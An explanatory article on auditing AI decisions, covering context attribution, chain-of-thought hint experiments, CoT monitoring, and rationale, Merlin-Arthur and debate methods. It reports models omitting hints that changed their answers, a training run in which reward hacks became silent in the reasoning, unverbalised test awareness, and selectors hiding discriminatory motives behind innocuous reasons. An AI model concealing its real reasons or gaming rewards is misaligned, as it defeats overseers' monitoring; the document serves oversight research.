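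4. Fit the formula log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is 1 if source i is in the subset and 0 if it is not. The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets a weight to zero unless the source clearly improves the predictions.
5. Read each weight as the source's score.

This is close to how LIME explains a credit score, with sentences in place of income and card balances.

The housing file has only eight possible subsets, so we can use them all and ignore the LASSO penalty. A source's weight is then the average log-odds with the source minus the average without it. With the payslip, the log-odds are always 2.9. Without it, they are 2.9 when the tax return is present and −2.9 when it is absent, which averages to zero. The payslip therefore gets a weight of 2.9, and the same calculation gives the tax return 2.9. The letter gets zero, because the average is the same with or without it.

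| Sources kept (with or without C) | Probability of the statement | Log-odds | Log-odds predicted by the fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95% | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| A only | 95% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| B only | 95% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 5% | −2.9 | −1.5 |

The weights identify the right pair, but the predictions are wrong by about 1.5 in every row. A sum cannot represent the fact that either document is enough, so it wrongly predicts, for instance, that deleting the payslip from the full file would lower the log-odds by 2.9. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this weakness and suggest holding out a few subsets to test the predictions. If the predictions are poor, the user should not trust the weights.

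One remedy is to add a term for each pair of sources. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) fit models that capture such interactions, but to measure the influence of training tasks and worked examples, not documents. In the housing case, the formula −2.9 + 5.9A + 5.9B − 5.9AB fits every row, apart from rounding.

Greater redundancy is harder to deal with. If ten sources all state the income, a random subset has a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaving out all ten. With 32 subsets, there is a 97 per cent chance that none does, in which case the statement's probability never falls and every source gets a weight of zero.

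### How well ContextCite works, and what it costs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Two contain questions about Wikipedia articles, and the third contains news stories to summarise. They compared ContextCite with leave-one-out scores, attention weights, gradients (which estimate how sensitive the output is to each word) and similarity of meaning. With only 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat all of them at finding the sources whose removal most reduced the statement's probability. Attention weights came close on Llama but did badly on Phi.

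In one example, a larger Llama model answered that the musician Steven Wilson had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. A sentence giving the album's release date scored highest (7.96), followed by one naming King Crimson among the bands he had worked with (5.17). An overseer could check the answer using those two sentences.

When an attacker had hidden text in a document to control the model's answer, ContextCite ranked that text as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time. This helps an overseer because a model following a hidden instruction is unlikely to cite it.

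Using 32 subsets takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the original answer. The runs can be done in parallel, and one set of runs covers every statement in the answer. The number of subsets needed grows mainly with the number of sources the model used, and only slowly with the length of the file. In another example, 32 subsets were enough for a text of 98 sentences because only two of them mattered.

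### Cheaper methods

Later methods reduce the computation in different ways and need different kinds of access to the model. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) use earlier results to choose each new subset instead of choosing at random. This cut the number of runs by up to 30 per cent, and it works on commercial models whose interfaces return word probabilities.

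*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes AT2, a method that does the deletions in advance. A model has many attention heads, components that each have their own attention weights, and some reveal much more than others about which text the model is using. AT2 deletes random parts of many training examples and learns how much to rely on each head. For a new answer, it only combines the attention weights the model has already computed. The results were about as good as those from fresh deletions and took several times less computation, but AT2 requires access to the model's internals.

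*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate every leave-one-out score at once. For a given accuracy, the number of model runs does not grow with the length of the prompt. The proof assumes that complicated interactions between parts of the prompt have little effect. The paper also proves that no method with the same kind of access could need substantially fewer runs. The experiments used a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The method needs gradients, so it too requires access to the model's internals. It also has the same weakness as leave-one-out scores, and would correctly but unhelpfully show that deleting the payslip changes nothing.

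An auditor who can't see a model's probabilities can still compare its answers. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and the small open model Qwen-3 8B questions with five retrieved passages each, then removed one passage, replaced it with an unhelpful passage on a related topic, or duplicated it. Removing or replacing a useful passage made the answers substantially worse, while duplicating it usually didn't affect them. On questions that depended on two passages, removing both harmed the answers far more than removing either one.

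### Training models to cite what they used

Because a computer can calculate deletion scores without human help, developers can also use them as a reward in training. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a citation if deleting the cited sentences makes the statement less likely and keeping only those sentences leaves it likely. When they add the two measures together, the probability with the full context cancels out:

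reward = log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

In the housing example, citing the payslip alone earns zero, because the tax return would still support the same answer if the payslip were deleted. Citing the doctor's letter earns −2.9, and citing both the payslip and the tax return earns 2.9. The reward therefore favours the complete citation that the applicant needs.

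The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that already wrote citations. The model generated ten sets of citations for each statement, and software kept the set with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer these sets to its original ones. Together, the two steps raised its citation quality score, which combines precision and recall, from 73.8 to 79.1.

A model can raise this reward by citing more text, as the *ERASER* scores suggested. In one experiment, training without correcting for length cut precision from 77.9 to 62.9 per cent and nearly doubled citation length. The researchers fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training data, so that length no longer distinguished good examples from bad ones. Precision then rose to 82.3 per cent.

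SelfCite's main result measures whether the cited text supports each statement, as judged by GPT-4o. The training reward came from a causal test, so the citations may well have become more faithful too, but the higher score does not prove it.

*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CRAFT, a training method with a different target. The model writes a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning and an answer. It earns rewards for following the format, listing the documents the dataset marks as correct, and getting the answer right. Another language model awards up to one more point based on four checks: the reasoning follows the plan, it cites only the listed documents, those documents support its claims, and the answer follows from the reasoning.

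Training a 7-billion-parameter model on these rewards raised its share of correct answers on MuSiQue, a difficult set of questions, from 35.8 to 53.1 per cent. The share of outputs that passed the judge's overall check rose from 58.5 to 83.9 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the simpler rewards, since the model still reached 51.5 and 82.0 per cent without the judge's reward.

These outputs are easier to audit, and the gain in accuracy is valuable in itself. But CRAFT never deletes a document to check whether the answer changes. A model that already knew an answer from training could earn the full reward by listing the right documents and writing reasoning that fits them. Liu and colleagues call their measure "faithfulness", but they state that it covers consistency and support, not the computation inside the model.

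### Answers that survive because the model already knew them

Deleting a document does not remove what the model has already learned from it, and this is the most serious objection to the method. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four attribution methods, including ContextCite, on cybersecurity questions. They trained three models on one collection of texts, then gave them passages from that collection and from another not used in this training. The methods' rankings of the passages changed considerably after training. When the researchers used the scores to guess which passages the models had already learned, the best result was 52 per cent, where 50 is chance.

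That test is somewhat harsh, because its labels record which collection a passage came from, not what the model did with it. Abbas and colleagues used a more direct standard, comparing deletion scores with the results of their altered-date test. On their scale, 0.5 is no better than chance at telling which claims relied on the sources, and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 on the six models, and deleting all the passages at once scored between 0.619 and 0.751. ContextCite, which they tried on one model with 64 subsets per claim, scored 0.507.

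Trinh and colleagues argue that rewards like SelfCite's are misleading when the model already knows a fact. Deleting the cited sentence then hardly lowers the statement's probability, so a good citation gets almost no reward.

One reply is that a low score is correct, because a document was not decisive if the model would have made the same statement without it. A score of zero is still ambiguous, since the source may be irrelevant, repeat another source or repeat what the model learned in training. Comparing the scores for necessity and sufficiency helps to separate these cases. In one test by Trinh and colleagues, the top-ranked passage alone gave a model 86 per cent of the benefit of having all six, but removing it lost only 25 per cent, evidently because the other passages contained much of the same information.

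Deleting a document also seldom shows what someone contesting a decision wants to know. The housing applicant, for example, wants to know what would happen if the payslip showed the correct income. An auditor can test that directly by replacing the wrong figure, everywhere it occurs, with the right one. The model is unlikely to have memorized a different figure for a private fact like this.

### Broken texts and long chains of steps

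Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John. If the statement's probability then falls, the cause may be the changed meaning rather than the missing evidence. Auditors can reduce the problem by deleting whole documents, or by substituting a similar document that lacks the key fact, as *CUE-R* does. They can also delete unrelated passages of the same length to measure how much the probability changes when the deleted text is irrelevant.

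Deleting sources can also understate a source's influence when one statement in an answer follows from an earlier one. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age depends on a source for the birth date. But the usual calculation leaves the first sentence in place while it deletes sources, so the model can still work out the age from it, and the original source gets a low score for the age.

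Agents make this much worse, because an agent may read a document, write a note about it and, twenty steps later, use only the note. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes a way to trace such chains from the final output back to the steps that influenced it, and from each of those to earlier ones. Adding this procedure to ContextCite improved every measure for all four models tested. An auditor still cannot use it to learn what the agent would have done if the document had been missing from the start, since the agent might have searched elsewhere and found the same fact. The auditor would have to rerun the whole task to find out, ideally with saved copies of the web pages.

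### What an auditor would need

Most people outside the company that runs a system can't perform any of these tests. The access they would need depends on the test.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|
| The decision and the cited documents | Whether the documents support the decision |
| The complete saved input, and the right to rerun the system on altered versions | Whether removing or correcting evidence changes the decision |
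| The probabilities of the original statement as well | Leave-one-out scores, ContextCite and SelfCite's measure |
| The model's internals as well | AT2, and the faster estimates by Liaw and colleagues |

A regulator would therefore have to make organisations save more than the documents they cite. They would also need to save the instructions to the model, every passage it received, the order of those passages, its output, and its exact version and settings. The organisation or its supplier would have to keep that version running until the deadline for appeals had passed. Otherwise the auditor might test a different model from the one that made the decision, which is also a risk in the humanities grants case.

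An auditor who can see the model's probabilities needs far fewer runs to detect a deletion's effect. Suppose that deleting a document lowers the probability of a refusal from 95 to 85 per cent. With probabilities, the auditor can detect the change by running the model once on each version of the file. An auditor who sees only "refuse" or "approve" would need about 140 runs on each version to have a good chance of detecting it. Even with probabilities, the auditor still has to use reruns to check whether the decision itself changes, because deleting a document that isn't decisive can also lower the probability of a refusal.

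The auditor could do all of this without the company handing over its model, by submitting altered files through a secure connection and receiving only decisions and probabilities. This would protect most trade secrets. Because the files contain personal data, the rules would have to specify who may alter and resubmit them. Using 32 subsets for each of 300 sampled decisions takes 9,600 runs, a small amount of computing for an organisation that makes millions of decisions.

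The auditor would also need some assurance that the company had connected the real system. Rerunning the unaltered files first and comparing the results with the recorded decisions would expose a crude substitute, but not software that recognises files with missing pages and treats them differently, as the discriminatory scoring systems did with artificial applicants. A regulator could make this deception harder by letting auditors send realistic altered files through the same channel as ordinary applications, without telling the company which files are altered.

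## Reasoning models that leave out the hint they followed

An auditor who deletes sources is searching for the decisive evidence. Researchers can skip the search by supplying that evidence themselves. They add a hint to a question, confirm that it changed the model's answer, and check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

The explanation in these experiments is usually the chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. Developers train models to write it because it improves their results on hard problems. Some AI companies also use software to check it for signs of misbehaviour. The chain of thought could serve as a statement of reasons too, provided it includes whatever determined the answer.

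### How the hint experiments work

Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question. The researcher picks a wrong option at random, say C, and asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The researcher keeps only the cases where the model switches to C, because in those the hint passes the but-for test. The researcher then measures the share of these cases in which the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

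*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the design to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

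Young repeated the experiment in early 2026 with 12 open models and 498 questions. Five of the six hint types added text to the question and produced 10,276 switched answers, about a third of attempts. The sixth only moved the target option to first place. It produced switches in 3 per cent of attempts, and some of those switches may have been ordinary variation between runs. Young left it out of the comparison of hint types.

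The share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. Two models, both with 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that his definition of an acknowledgment was broader. All 12 models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to those newer models.

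### What counts as a mention

A model might write, "The professor says C, but let me work it out", and then produce an argument for C. The results depend heavily on whether that counts as mentioning the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied different tests to the same 10,276 switched answers. One test searched the reasoning for set phrases such as "the professor said" and accepted any match. If it found none, three language models voted on whether the answer depended on the hint. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case and did not accept a passing reference. The table shows the percentage of switched answers that passed each test.

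| What the hint stated | Switched answers | Phrase search, then vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is C | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model itself chose C in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| The question's metadata lists C as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects C | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| A stolen answer key gives C | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |
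| All five | 10,276 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

The choice of test also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the phrase search and vote, but seventh by Claude's verdicts. Young did not have people label a sample of the cases, so nobody knows which test was more accurate.

The better test depends on what the overseer needs. An overseer screening thousands of answers for outside influence could treat any mention of the professor as a reason to look closer. But one who wants the principal reasons for a decision needs the stricter test, because a model could pass the looser one by restating everything in the file.

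Most people would see only the final answer, which mentioned the hint far less often than the reasoning did. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent.

Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgment of the hint. A more mundane explanation may be that the final answer to a multiple-choice question is short and nobody had asked what influenced it. Either way, an organisation that saves only the answer discards the model's reasoning, which is the text most likely to name the decisive evidence.

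### Whether leaving out the hint makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these experiments confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. No short text could list everything that affected a model's computation. They took reasoning that did not mention the hint and replaced it with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, so the written steps had helped produce those answers despite omitting the hint.

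They also asked each question many times to see whether at least one explanation would mention the hint. With 16 attempts, the small model Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor at least once for nearly 90 per cent of the questions. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or was a mark beside the suggested option.

If a model mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of its explanations, independently each time, it would still have an 89 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. The 90 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that a single explanation, which is all a person refused a loan gets, is likely to mention the hint.

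The distinction is sound, because reasoning can help produce an answer and still leave out the hint. But it does little to help the person refused, who can't contest a factor that the explanation omits.

### When the model needs its written reasoning

Many hint experiments use questions that a model could answer without writing out any reasoning, so the reasoning it does write may only justify an answer it had already reached. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that written reasoning reveals much more when a task is too hard to do without it, because the model then has to put the important steps into words. In their experiments on such tasks, monitoring the reasoning worked almost perfectly.

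*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on difficult classification tasks. In one, a model has to choose among ten thyroid conditions using a patient's test results, medical history, age and sex. The researchers counted the written reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the right diagnosis when made to answer immediately.

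To find out whether a fact mattered, they deleted the sentence containing it and compared the results over at least a thousand runs. Let p₁ be the share of runs with the right diagnosis when the fact is in the file, and p₀ the share when it is missing. Then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of the right diagnoses that must have depended on the fact. If the model is right 50 per cent of the time with the patient's sex and 40 per cent without it, R is 0.2, so the fact was decisive for at least a fifth of the right answers. It may have contributed to more, because some patients' other results would have led to the same diagnosis anyway. The researchers then divide the share of right answers whose reasoning actually uses the fact by R, and cap the result at 1. If the reasoning uses the patient's sex in 2 per cent of the right answers, the score is 0.1.

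With the model Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct thyroid diagnoses that needed written reasoning, and a field called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24 per cent. The reasoning almost never used either, and both scored close to zero. Age and sex also scored well below 1 on a second medical task.

One possible explanation is that the fact affects the answer only at the end, after the model has finished reasoning. To test this, Bürger and colleagues added the fact to the question, kept the reasoning that had been written without it, and measured how much the answer changed. This change was only about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine field. Most of the fact's influence therefore came through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning did not cite the fact as a reason.

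This narrows the reply from Emmons and colleagues but doesn't refute it. Bürger and colleagues think that reasoning may still reveal a fact when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it, and that the earlier experiments probably tested cases like this. A monitor could then catch a model working through a complicated plan but miss that an applicant's age had swayed a long assessment, and discrimination cases may well resemble the assessment more than the plan.

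The study also has limits. Its largest model had 31 billion parameters, and the experiments took about 5,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. A model that listed every fact as influential would get a perfect score. R describes a large set of runs, so it cannot show whether one patient's sex affected her diagnosis.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Developers might try to solve the problem by training models to keep bad reasons out of their reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that did this by accident, because a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of earning a high score without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

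Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the rise in unmentioned shortcuts.

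The 61 per cent would be misleading by itself. As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silently and 89 openly. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a great improvement.

This was one small run, and no released model came from it. Models can also become less likely to mention hints without any penalty on their reasoning. According to Young, when Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that increased their use of hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

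The result is still a warning to anyone writing rules about stated reasons. If a regulator reads refusal notices and fines only lenders whose stated reasons look bad, a lender can avoid the fine by changing either its decisions or its notices, and changing the notices is usually cheaper. Critics of such rules predict this kind of box-ticking.

The penalty in Google's run discouraged the model from mentioning a shortcut but apparently not from keeping quiet about it. A lender that hides its real reason, by contrast, breaks US credit law, though it risks punishment only if somebody can find out. A regulator could maintain that risk by testing a sample of decisions on altered files, and by punishing an unlawful decision at least as heavily when the notice concealed the reason as when the notice disclosed it. Google draws a similar lesson for training and does not penalise what its models write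 in their reasoning.

### Reading the cause from a model's internal activity

Researchers are also trying to learn what influenced a model without relying on what it writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that uses two language models. One turns the activations of the model under study into a plain English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out something important should score worse.

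Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write that down. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, which was sensible because the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true.

The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but in December 2026 its interpretability team judged them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

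An accurate description might show that the model had registered an applicant's age, but it would not settle why the model refused them, because a model can register a fact that makes no difference to its decision. The auditor would still have to change the age and run the case again. Hint experiments can help measure how far to trust tools that produce such descriptions, since the researcher knows which answers the hint changed and can count how often the descriptions mention the hint.

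## Systems that must decide from the evidence they show

Developers can split a system into two parts, one that selects some of the evidence and one that makes the decision from that evidence alone. Hints, deletions and readings of a model's internal activity, by contrast, are ways to investigate a decision made by a system that had access to its whole input. If the deciding part of the housing agency's software received only the payslip, it could not have read the tax return, so developers would not need a deletion test to rule that out.

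### Choosing the words first

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built an early system of this kind for beer reviews. One network, the selector, picks words from a review. A second, the predictor, uses only those words to estimate how the reviewer rated the beer's look, smell or feel in the mouth. Lei and colleagues trained the two together to minimise

cost = prediction error + λ₁ × (words picked) + λ₂ × (switches between picked and unpicked words)

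The second term keeps the selection short and the third favours whole phrases. The selector learned without labels showing which words to pick. When it picked words about a beer's look, 96.3 per cent came from sentences that annotators had marked as about look, compared with 80.6 per cent for a model that chose words by attention weights.

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) describes FRESH, a method that trains two networks one after the other because training them together is unstable. The first model reads the whole text, and software scores how important each word was to that model. The software keeps the highest-scoring words or passage, usually 10 to 30 per cent of the text, and a new classifier learns from these extracts alone. The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first model, because the classifier that makes the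 decision never sees the rest of the text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that, with this method, it is hard to explain why the software chose a particular extract.

### How the selector can pass on the answer

That gap is serious. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that first classifies the whole review itself, then passes on the first word if the review is positive and the first two words if it is negative. Here are two invented reviews.

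| Review | Selector's hidden verdict | Words passed on | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting was wonderful | Positive | The | Positive |
| The plot made no sense | Negative | The plot | Negative |

The predictor only has to learn that one displayed word means positive and two mean negative. It decides from the displayed words alone and is as accurate as the selector, but the words don't explain the decision. A reader would soon notice this code, so Zheng and colleagues suggest a version that is harder to spot, in which the selector makes its hidden decision and then passes on the three most positive or most negative words to match.

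Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for such codes in real systems. They gave a separate network the positions of the selected words, but not the words themselves, and had it guess the classification. On one set of film reviews, where chance is 50 per cent, it guessed correctly 69.1 per cent of the time from the selections made by Lei and colleagues' method and 54.2 per cent from those made by FRESH. The positions could be informative without any code, for instance if reviewers tend to put complaints near the end. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that their result does not prove that the predictors used the positions, only that nothing in the design prevents them from doing so.

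They also describe a problem that can arise without a code. Suppose a film review mentions Iran and says the writer was disappointed that the film was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with bad reviews, so it classifies this one as negative and passes the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which also classifies the review as negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the result, but the reader sees only "disappointed", which looks like a legitimate reason. A lender could use a selector in the same way to hide a forbidden motive.

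People also find it hard to work out what a selector is doing. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film reviews with harmless alternatives, such as "slice" for "piece". Even when the classification stayed the same, the selected words changed in 23 per cent of cases for one model and 34 per cent for another. Graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing. This shows that the selection was unpredictable, but not that it hid a decision.

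One remedy is to keep the predictor from learning patterns in what the selector chooses. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a predictor to estimate the answer from any subset of the input, regardless of which parts the selector would choose. A predictor trained this way should not learn to treat "The" as a sign of praise. But if the selector chose "disappointed" because it had reacted to "Iran", the predictor could still predict a bad review, since "disappointed" is some evidence of one.

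Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to reverse the order. The predictor decides from the full text, the selector then finds an extract, and the predictor must reach the same decision from the extract alone. This does not reduce accuracy, and it guarantees that the extract is sufficient for the decision. But it no longer guarantees that the decision was based only on the extract, so "disappointed" could pass the check here too.

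### A helpful prover and a deceptive one

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) introduced a second selector, trained to make the predictor answer wrongly. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a measurable guarantee. Its terms come from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

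Arthur, the verifier, sees one piece of evidence from a case and must name the class or answer "Don't know!" The evidence comes either from Merlin, who is trained to lead Arthur to the right answer, or from Morgana, who is trained to lead him to a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which one sent it. Both can show him only evidence that is in the case.

Suppose the task is to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could settle on a code in which a patch of sea means "boat" and a patch of sky means "island". Morgana can then fool Arthur into answering "island" by showing him the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur's best response is to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to show him part of the boat.

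Two error rates, ε_c and ε_s, measure how well this works. Completeness means that Arthur names the right class from Merlin's evidence at least 1 − ε_c of the time. Soundness means that Morgana gets him to name the wrong class at most ε_s of the time. Both limits must hold for each class separately. An answer of "Don't know!" counts as a failure for completeness but not for soundness.

The theorem uses these rates to put a lower limit on the precision of Merlin's evidence. To find the precision, take the evidence Merlin shows for a random case, look up all the cases that contain the same evidence, and calculate what share of them belong to the same class. Averaged over cases,

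precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B)

B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. α measures how often Morgana succeeds compared with Merlin on cases where she could use the same kind of evidence he does. κ measures a pattern in the data that Wäldchen and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation.

They illustrate κ with an example of six fish and six fruits, where κ is 6. One class has a separate picture of each fish and a seventh picture of all six fruits. The other has a separate picture of each fruit and a seventh picture of all six fish. If Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, Arthur is wrong on only two of the 14 pictures. Yet each fish occurs once in each class, so seeing one gives no information about the class, and the precision is only 50 per cent.

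The theorem guarantees a precision of at least 90 per cent if both error rates are 5 per cent, the classes are equal in size and κ/α is 1. If κ/α is 10, the guarantee falls to about 61 per cent. κ is hard to calculate for a complicated dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues assume it is small and suspect that Merlin could not easily exploit a large value. In experiments with handwritten digits, the measured precision never fell below the lower limit they calculated on this assumption. This is encouraging, but the tests were small and used only two digits at a time. The theorem covers only tasks with two classes and one correct answer for each case.

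In a test closer to a real decision, the researchers used census records to train the system to accept men and reject women. Merlin showed Arthur one field from each record and was penalised for showing the field "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin learned to show education for men and working hours for women. The choice of field revealed the person's sex, so the system kept discriminating while showing reasons that looked harmless. When the researchers required high soundness, Merlin went back to showing "sex" despite the penalty. With a much larger penalty, Merlin hid the field, and accuracy fell to 45 per cent, close to chance, so the discrimination stopped.

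The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from these records. With those fields included, Merlin could use them to signal a person's sex, because they are good evidence of it. The method therefore prevents arbitrary codes but not proxies. An overseer can at least see a proxy and object to it.

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from hiring software. An auditor would bring her own Morgana and treat the system's past decisions as the correct answers, so the audit would show what the decisions were based on, not whether they were good. Her Morgana would also have to be about as powerful as the employer's Merlin, or α would be low and the guarantee weak. This is easy for short forms. A form with 14 fields, for example, has only 3,432 possible sets of seven, and a computer can try them all.

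### Debates over a few pixels

Merlin and Morgana approach Arthur separately, whereas in a debate both sides show their evidence to the judge in the same case. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and tested a simple version on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a network that could not see the picture. Two programs that could see it, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, took turns revealing single pixels that were not black. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them.

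The researchers had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels and kept it fixed, so it could not develop a code with either debater. The table shows the judge's accuracy in per cent.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, both claims fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

The judge has an easier task in the last column, which shows the best results. Once both claims are fixed, it only compares two digits, so guessing would be right half the time. In the other two columns, it chooses among ten. Comparing only those two columns, the gain is 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six, which is still good when an opponent picks half of the evidence.

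Many of the successful lies were claims that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. An honest debater could have refuted "8" by pointing to a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. A system that can display only what is present cannot show that something is absent, even when that absence is decisive evidence.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people debate in words whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each debater may reveal one pixel. If one debater says that a certain spot is a cat's green eye, an opponent who knows this is false can reveal the pixel and win. Leaving it hidden amounts to admitting that the claim is true, so the threat of revealing a pixel can settle many points without anyone doing so. In informal games the honest player usually won, but the researchers reported no formal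 results.

### Quotations from a text the judge cannot read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used quotations as evidence instead of pixels. Each question was about a science-fiction story of roughly 7,000 tokens (word pieces) and had two possible answers. Two copies of a language model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge could not read the story, but a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

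The tool checks only that the quoted words appear in the story. A debater can still quote them out of context, but the opponent can then quote the surrounding text. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the model. These are the percentages of correct answers.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | With the full text |
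|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 | at least 89 (from an earlier study) |
| Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

People who saw only the debate, in a transcript of at most 900 words, did almost as well as people who had read the story. When the human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater arguing for the right answer made a weak case, often by choosing poor quotations. When they got a consultancy wrong, it was usually because they failed to draw out the key quotations from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. Real assistants are wrong less than half the time, though, so 78 per cent is probably too pessimistic for them.

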